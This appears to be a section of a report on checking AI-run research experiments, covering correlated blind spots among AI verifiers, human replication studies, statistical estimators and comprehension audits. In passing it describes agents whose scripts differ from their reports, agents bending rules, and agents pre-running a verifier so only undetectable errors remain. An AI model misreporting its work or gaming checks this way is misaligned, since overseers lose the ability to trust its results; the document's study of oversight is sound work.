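An AI verifier also has to leave its own records. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous post in which agents based on Claude and ChatGPT tried to replicate work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third agent checked the results. The post listed problems but included no data or code, so nobody could tell whether the mistakes were the economists' or the agents'.

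### Shared blind spots

An AI verifier may miss an error for the same reason that the AI agent made it. Wang and colleagues' figures hint at this. Codex and Claude audited the same results, and the table shows how many each judged invalid when the agents had worked from the original code.

| Agent that ran the experiments | Results audited | Flagged by Codex | Flagged by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
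| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |

When auditing experiments run by Gemini and the oldest Claude model, Claude flagged about two thirds as many results as Codex did. For experiments run by the two newer Claude models, Claude flagged only four results, while Codex flagged 94. If most of Codex's flags were right, a laboratory that used Claude both to run and to audit these experiments would have missed most of the problems.

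Wang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and other explanations are possible. The newer models may have bent the rules in borderline ways that Codex judges more harshly, and a few papers could account for most of the difference. But Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent study also shared blind spots, because many ran on the same model families.

The obvious remedy is a verifier from a different developer. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built an automated research system in which a reviewer from another model family re-runs each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. This costs little extra and seems worth doing everywhere. It does not guarantee independence, though, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes many researchers' bad habits.

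How much a second verifier helps depends heavily on how similar it is to the first. Suppose each misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of flaws get past both. If half of each verifier's misses are flaws that neither could ever recognise, about 11% get past both. If they always miss the same flaws, the second verifier adds nothing. The laboratory can count how often the two disagree, but when they agree, both could be right or both could be wrong.

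### People and AI compared directly

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised comparison of people and AI on this kind of work. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social-science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to re-run selected results, look for errors in the code and suggest further tests of the conclusion.

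Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper or looking at the data or code themselves.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
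| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The study will appear in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but the teams did the work between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models ran in a chat window, and people had to upload files and sometimes run the code for them. The 37% is therefore mostly of historical interest. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound on what AI could do.

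The AI-assisted teams' result may hold for longer. They could do everything the human-only teams could, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code when they should have read the code themselves. The size of the gap is uncertain because error counts varied a lot between teams.

People were not very reliable either. On average, the teams missed 85% of the known errors in their papers, and the study's estimates imply that human-only teams missed almost 80%. The teams had only part of a day to look for errors, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a verdict is right because a person gave it.

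### Using a human sample to correct the AI

A laboratory can combine AI checks of every experiment with human reproduction of a few. Suppose an AI verifier flags 120 of the 1,000 experiments, or 12%. People then redo a random 60. The AI flagged six of these (10%), but people find that 12 are flawed (20%). In the sample, the AI's rate is ten points too low, so the laboratory adds ten points to the AI's overall rate:

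estimated error rate = AI rate over all + (human rate − AI rate in the sample)

= 12% + (20% − 10%) = 22%.

The estimate is higher than the 20% that people found because the sample, by chance, contained a slightly smaller share of flagged experiments than the whole list does. It therefore probably contained a smaller share of flawed ones too.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It is right on average however bad the AI is, as long as the sample is random and the human verdicts are correct. An AI that flagged experiments at random would only make the estimate noisier.

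Whether the combination is more precise than the human sample alone depends on how often the AI and the people disagree about individual experiments. The standard error is

√((D − b²) / n),

where D is the share of sampled experiments on which they disagree, b is the human rate minus the AI rate in the sample, and n is the sample size. The 60 human verdicts alone have a margin of error of 10.1 percentage points. The table shows how the combined margin depends on how many of the AI's six flags in the sample people confirm.

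| Flags confirmed (of 6) | Disagreements (of 60) | Margin of error | Human-only sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.6 points | 107 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.9 points | 78 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.0 points | 61 |
| 3 | 12 | 11.0 points | 51 |

If all six flags are right, the AI is worth 47 extra human reproductions, or 141 days of work at three days each. If only three are right, the laboratory would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the AI. In general, the combination wins if the correlation between the AI and human verdicts is greater than

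σ(AI) / (2 × σ(human)),

where σ is the standard deviation of each set of verdicts, scored 1 for flawed and 0 for sound. In this example the threshold is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38.

The laboratory can avoid having to choose by giving the AI's information a weight, w:

estimated error rate = human rate + w × (AI rate over all − AI rate in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. The best weight is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the AI's verdicts. When people confirm three of the six flags, the best weight is one third. This gives an estimate of 20.7% with a margin of 9.8 points, slightly narrower than the margin from the human sample alone. With only 60 experiments, the weight is uncertain, so the real gain would be smaller.

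Current AI auditors look accurate enough to help. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Codex disagreed with the human labels on only 12 of 818 results. At that rate, combining its verdicts with 60 human ones would be about as precise as 186 human verdicts alone. But a sample of 60 would have a 41% chance of containing no disagreements, and the formula would then give a margin of error of zero. That would be too small, because by the rule of three, 60 experiments without a disagreement are still compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 5%.

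The AI should finish checking every experiment before the random draw, and people should record their verdicts before they see the AI's. The draw must also include experiments that the AI passed. An estimate of 22% implies about 220 flawed experiments, but the AI flagged only 120, so at least 100 of the 880 it passed are flawed. The random sample should contain about six of these flawed experiments. They may show what kind of error the AI overlooks, and the laboratory can then have it recheck every experiment for that error.

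The formula also treats human verdicts as the truth, so the 22% is the share that people would have judged flawed if they had redone all 1,000. But human reference answers can be wrong too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), experts reviewed physics problems that models had supposedly got wrong, and most of the cases they audited had a faulty reference answer, a grading mistake or an unclear question. After they fixed or removed these problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. When an AI verifier and a human reproducer disagree, the laboratory should therefore have someone else investigate before assuming the AI is wrong. A checker's suggested correction can speed up the investigation. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes identified in published AI papers.

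AI verdicts lose their value for this calculation if agents can run the same verifier before they submit. Agents would fix whatever the verifier flagged, so the rate of flaws it found would fall to zero. This would improve the experiments, but the remaining errors would be those the verifier cannot detect. If people still found flaws in 10% of the sample, the formula would give 0% + (10% − 0%), which is the human rate.

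### People who use AI while reproducing

Independence rules out help from the AI system that ran the experiment, but not from every AI tool. A complete ban would slow each reproduction and might be hard for a laboratory to enforce.

A more recent study, *DiscoveryAgent*, found more encouraging results than Brodeur and colleagues did on whether AI helps people find errors. Eight people had an hour to find 36 errors planted in an AI-written paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors, while the four who could also question an AI audit agent with access to the full record found 3.50. The groups were tiny, and even the better one missed about 90% of the errors. The planted errors also misrepresented what was in the code or logs, so they could be found by tracing the paper's claims back to those sources, which is the kind of check AI does best. The study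 doesn't show that AI helps people notice a badly designed experiment.

Wang and colleagues let people use coding agents, under strict rules, to produce the reference results for their benchmark. Five people reproduced each result on separate servers, with separate agent sessions, and could not reuse one another's scripts. They had to choose any unspecified settings before seeing scores, and to inspect the code the agents wrote. These rules stop people from copying one another, but five sessions with the same model could still make the same mistake.

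A laboratory could adapt these rules by having people make the choices where errors are often hard to spot, such as how to split the data, which examples to exclude and what to measure. An agent from a different developer could then write the routine code. In the duplicates experiment, the researcher would decide to keep the test reviews unchanged and check that the new script does not alter them. The researcher would also record which parts the AI wrote, so that the laboratory could later compare results with and without its help.

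The main appeal of using AI is speed. If AI cut a re-implementation from three days to one, the laboratory could redo 180 experiments a month instead of 60 with the same staff. At an error rate near 10%, the margin of error would fall from 7.6 percentage points to 4.4. But if AI help also made people miss 40% of flaws instead of 20%, they would find flaws in about 6% of experiments instead of 8%, leaving aside false alarms. A larger sample would not correct that underestimate.

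The laboratory can measure this loss with the same formula. Each month, it could use 120 of its 180 person-days to redo 120 experiments with AI help, and the other 60 to have different people redo a random 20 of them without AI. It would then use the unaided verdicts to correct the aided ones, just as the human sample is used to correct the AI verifier. Twenty pairs a month are too few to show a small difference, but after six months the laboratory would have 120 pairs.

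## Does redoing experiments keep researchers' understanding sound?

Even if AI verifiers caught every error, a laboratory might still want people to redo experiments because they may learn about choices and weak points missing from the original reports. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI-run experiments. The closest evidence comes from programmers who wrote code with or without AI, and from university courses in which students replicate published work.

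The report on duplicate reviews tells a reader that the agent removed duplicates and that accuracy rose by two points. To redo the experiment, a researcher has to write a new script and decide whether "ok" and "OK!" are duplicates, whether to remove duplicates before or after setting the test reviews aside, and whether to train for as many steps on fewer reviews. The agent made the same decisions, mostly without mentioning them. A researcher who has made them knows where to look when a later result seems odd. Collins's laser builders had similar unwritten knowledge.

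A researcher who knows one experiment this well may still not know how the research programme's results depend on each other, why people abandoned some directions, or how far to trust the agents. For example, they could know every line of the duplicates experiment and have no idea whether agents get one experiment in ten wrong or one in three.

### Writing code and approving it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 65%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations.

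The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the programmers how the library works. If so, researchers who re-implement an experiment may learn the most from the errors they have to fix.

Writing the code may not be essential, though. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked it how the code worked, and averaged 86%. Typing out the AI's code by hand was no better than pasting it in. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so this is only weak evidence that a researcher who questions an agent about its code could learn as much as one who rewrites it.

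*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing building with reviewing. In the study, 54 computer science students programmed a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code for them. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Afterwards, both groups answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower.

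Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The reviewers had somewhat stronger backgrounds than the students who didn't review, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. This is the best evidence that reading code is a poor substitute for writing it.

The evidence is weaker for the kind of understanding a laboratory needs most. The agent group was not clearly worse at answering questions about how the page would behave if a piece of code changed. The two groups did about equally well when they had to extend their programs without the agent, apparently because the agent users understood less but started from better code.

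Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared how well people find errors in code they wrote alone and code they produced with an AI chat. Each of the 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, produced one short piece of code each way, and Oertel and colleagues then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone and took 20% less time. Memory presumably explains part of this advantage, because people can notice that a line they wrote has changed. A researcher comparing their own script with the agent's would have a similar advantage, but it would not carry over to the agent's next experiment.

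Not every study finds a loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), eight of 15 programmers understood an existing body of code less well when they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and seven understood it better. A study that small could easily miss a real difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises wider research showing that AI help can improve performance on the task at hand while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how people use the AI. It adds that companies' usage data show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. A laboratory therefore can't rely on its agent logs to show whether its researchers are losing their understanding of the work.

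In all these experiments, people wrote something new and small. Nobody rebuilt an existing experiment or compared rebuilding one with reading its report. Still, the results suggest that researchers who have an AI agent write the new script will miss much of what they could learn from re-implementing the experiment themselves.

### Replication as a way of teaching

University courses come closer to the task because their students replicate other people's experiments, but hardly anyone has measured what the students learn.

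Frank and Saxe (2012), in *Teaching Replication*, describe methods courses at MIT and Stanford in which psychology students repeat recent published experiments. In their experience, novices who only read a paper are easily distracted by a striking conclusion. Students who have to repeat the experiment look closely at the methods, work out why the original researchers made each choice, and check the statistics to see whether repeating it is likely to be worth the effort. Frank and Saxe judged more than half of the projects good enough to count as real replications. They had no comparison group and did not test what students had learned, so their evidence is their own experience as teachers who favour the method.

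Their explanation of why it works is useful for an AI laboratory. When students repeat a classic experiment and get a different result, everyone assumes the students made a mistake, so they have little reason to be careful. With a recent finding, nobody knows the answer. Laboratory staff would also have little reason to be careful if they assumed the agent was right and blamed the person whenever a reproduction failed.

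Frank and Saxe also acknowledge that in a replication, the original researchers have already chosen the question and designed the experiment, which is why students can finish in a term. Redoing experiments therefore gives little practice in deciding what is worth investigating, which is a large part of understanding a research programme.

Two machine-learning courses in the Netherlands are closer in subject. At Delft, students spent about 13 hours a week for eight weeks reproducing a paper in groups of two to four. Yildiz, Hung and colleagues surveyed 43 of them (*ReproducedPapers.org*, 2020), and most said they had learned something new about the scientific process and become more critical of published results. In Amsterdam, groups of three or four worked full time for a month on a paper about fairness, transparency or a related topic, re-implementing its method or extending the existing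 code. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68% of the 79 students who returned a form were satisfied with the course. One student wrote that they used to take papers at face value but would now read them more sceptically.

The students' work was often valuable. In the second year, 30 Amsterdam groups submitted reports to an international reproducibility challenge, which accepted nine. But the students were almost new to research papers, and experienced researchers may have less to learn from redoing experiments.

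Students can also become more critical without becoming better judges, and neither course tested whether they could tell a sound paper from a flawed one. About 40% of the reproductions users had posted on the Delft group's website were failures, so more suspicion was probably justified there. But if a laboratory's agents are wrong 10% of the time, a researcher who doubts everything after one bad experience will waste a lot of effort.

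Re-running an experiment's code seems to teach much less than re-implementing it. In *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), Storks, Yu and colleagues had 93 students each run the published code from one of three papers on language processing. On average, the students got within 3% of the reported results. Yet their scores on questions about the paper varied widely, and those who understood it better did not find the reproduction significantly quicker or easier. Setting up the code took from less than an hour to nearly 30 hours, and the most common complaint was missing information about which software to install. Students could evidently reproduce a result without understanding it, and they spent much of their effort on problems unrelated to the science.

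### The person responsible or an outsider?

If rebuilding an experiment teaches people about it, the researcher responsible for the experiment has the most use for that knowledge, because they accepted the agent's conclusion, will answer questions about it, and will decide what to try next. But they are also the least independent person available, since they may have told colleagues about the result and they know which answer would be convenient. An outsider has no such stake, but the detailed knowledge they gain of someone else's work may be of little use to them a month later.

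| Who redoes the experiment | Independence | Who gains the knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher responsible | Low | The person who needs it most | May explain away a failure |
| A colleague on the same team | Limited | The team | May share the team's assumptions |
| Someone about to build on the result | Low if their project needs it to be true | The next user | Tends to learn only about popular results |
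| A researcher from another team | High | Mostly the other team | Has to learn an unfamiliar project |
| A permanent reproduction team | High | The reproduction team | Other researchers get the findings second-hand |

A permanent team would probably become the best judge of the agents, because its members would see failures from every project. But the researchers who accept the agents' work would still be approving experiments they had never examined in detail. Rotating people through the team for six months at a time would spread the knowledge, but newcomers would need training.

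The laboratory could also split the sample, with outsiders redoing 40 randomly chosen experiments and the responsible researchers redoing another 20. It would estimate its error rate from the 40 alone, with slightly less precision. This would serve both aims without adding work, but it would reach only 20 responsible researchers a month.

The laboratory could instead involve the responsible researcher in every case without letting them decide the outcome:

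1. Before the outsider starts, the responsible researcher writes down what result they expect and how the experiment handled its main choices, such as the treatment of test data.
2. The outsider re-implements the experiment and records a result.
3. The responsible researcher compares that result with their prediction and, if the two programs disagree, helps trace the cause.

This takes the responsible researcher half a day per experiment, which adds 30 person-days to the 180 that the outsiders need. In the duplicates experiment, the researcher would probably write that the test reviews were left unchanged, then discover that they had been changed. The researcher would probably remember from this that an agent's script can differ from its report. Researchers will learn less when the results agree, as they usually will. This arrangement looks like the best default for a laboratory that wants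 both a reliable estimate of its error rate and better-informed researchers, although nobody has tried it.

### The 940 experiments nobody redid

One objection is that redoing 60 experiments in every 1,000 leaves almost all of the work unseen. Each researcher sees even less of it. If 200 researchers share the reproductions, each redoes about four experiments a year, while the agents finish 60 a year for every researcher. Redoing four scattered experiments is not enough to understand a research programme.

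Defenders of the practice can reply that it corrects researchers' general picture of how reliable the agents are. Someone who has read only tidy reports may believe that agents are almost never wrong, and reproducing a random sample of experiments gives them an estimate of the actual error rate.

The reply is right about the sample as a whole but wrong about each researcher's own experience. Suppose 10% of experiments are flawed and each researcher redoes four a year. About two thirds of the researchers (0.9^4, or 66%) would find no flawed experiments that year, and might trust the agents more than before. Most of the others would find one in four, and might conclude that agents are wrong 25% of the time. Only the pooled results of all 720 reproductions, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, would give everyone a reasonable estimate.

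So the laboratory has to share what it finds. It could write a short account of each flawed experiment, about six a month, explaining what the agent did and why the report looked convincing. Each would take a few minutes to read. The laboratory could also ask researchers to estimate, before each reproduction, how likely it is to succeed, and show them their record at the end of the year. This would take almost no effort and would show whether their trust in the agents was becoming more accurate.

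Sharing results does much less for knowledge of the research programme. Researchers can't learn from a correct error rate why a line of work was dropped, or which of last month's findings depend on a doubtful one. Choosing experiments deliberately helps with this. If 50 experiments use the same data-loading script, someone who rebuilds it learns about all 50. A new team member could start by redoing the two or three experiments on which most of the team's later work rests. These reproductions would not count towards the error rate, but people are likely to learn more about the programme from them than from random draws.

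### Questioning researchers without redoing anything

A laboratory that cares mainly about understanding could test it directly. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors study a piece of work and then spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

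The auditors expect the team to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process deeply, and to know the findings and their analysis well. They do not expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. For each important point, at least one person on the team must be able to answer the auditors' questions. If nobody can, the team fails the audit, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has gained the missing understanding.

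An experiment can pass an audit and fail a reproduction, or the reverse. A team that can explain every detail of a badly designed test might pass the audit, because Bodkin and colleagues do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. An outsider might reproduce a result perfectly even though the person who accepted it never understood it. In the duplicates experiment, an auditor who had noticed how the script treats the test reviews could ask about it and expose the researcher's ignorance. If the auditor had missed it too, the researcher could give a confident, wrong answer and pass. A re-implementation would probably expose the mistake even if nobody thought to ask about it.

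The prospect of an audit may also improve researchers' understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify automated advice. A researcher who might be questioned about an experiment has a reason to read the code beforehand. Redoing randomly chosen experiments creates that incentive only if the person responsible for each experiment has to take part.

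Audits do not clearly take less time than re-implementations. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of arranging access. That is about 52 hours per audit, compared with 24 hours for a three-day re-implementation. However, an audit can cover work built from hundreds of agent runs, so it may cover far more per hour. Each audit would also take only about seven hours of the laboratory's own staff time, which matters if the laboratory is busy.

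Redoing experiments would work well alongside audits of researchers' understanding. Redoing the central experiment would be a sensible remedy for a team that had failed an audit, and since the team is judged as a whole, one member's knowledge of that experiment might be enough to pass the next audit. Audit questions could also be used to test whether redoing experiments teaches people anything. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if their pilot found no gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff were well informed or the questions were too weak. Comparing the answers of people who had redone an experiment with those of people who hadn't would help to distinguish the two.

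### A trial that would settle the matter

A laboratory could find out within a few months whether redoing experiments improves understanding. It would choose three unrelated AI-run experiments of similar difficulty and randomly assign each participant one to redo, one to read about, and one to skip. Each participant would serve as their own comparison, much as in Oertel and colleagues' study.

Each participant would have three days to re-implement one experiment without AI, and three days to study the report, code and full execution record of another. The time would be equal because otherwise the trial might show only that people learn more in three days than in fifteen minutes. For a third experiment, participants would see only the short summary that any colleague would see.

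Reading AI-written code thoroughly would be a change from normal practice. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who program for research. Of their accounts of checking AI-written code, 53% mentioned running it and only 19% mentioned reading it.

The tests should come after participants have finished with all three experiments, so that the first test doesn't prompt anyone to study harder for the next. They would cover each kind of understanding separately:

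- **The experiment.** Participants predict the results of variations that nobody has run yet, such as leaving the test reviews unchanged, and look for errors in the code and report. The laboratory then runs the variations to score the predictions.
- **The research programme.** They predict the results of follow-up experiments in the same project and identify which earlier findings would fall if this one were wrong.
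- **The agents.** They estimate the chance that each of 20 other experiments is sound. About half should be flawed, because if only two were, someone who trusted everything would score almost as well as someone who could tell the difference.

Trust in the agents is the hardest thing to test in this design, because redoing one experiment may change how a participant sees all the others. The laboratory should therefore test trust by comparing people who have so far only redone an experiment with people who have so far only read about one. It should also use real errors from past reproductions wherever possible, and repeat some of the tests three months later to see what people remember.

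Keeping AI out of the reproductions may be the biggest practical problem. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A laboratory could also check screen recordings, or use computers without access to AI.

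The trial need not be large. Suppose redoing an experiment improves test scores by 0.4 standard deviations compared with reading, about half the effects that Shen and Tamkin and Balepur and colleagues measured. With separate groups, an 80% chance of detecting this would take about 98 people per group, or almost 300 in all. When everyone experiences every condition, the number needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) / d²,

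where d is the effect in standard deviations and r is the correlation between one person's scores in two conditions. If r is 0.5, this comes to 49 people. With a day of tests each, they would spend about 350 person-days, or roughly two months' work for the reproduction programme. The comparison of trust in the agents would be less precise, because it uses separate groups.

Participants should start with experiments they did not commission, since the researcher responsible for an experiment already knows something about it. The laboratory would then need a second round to see whether responsible researchers gain as much. If three days of close reading taught them as much as rebuilding, the laboratory could leave reproduction to a permanent team and have the responsible researchers study the agents' code instead.
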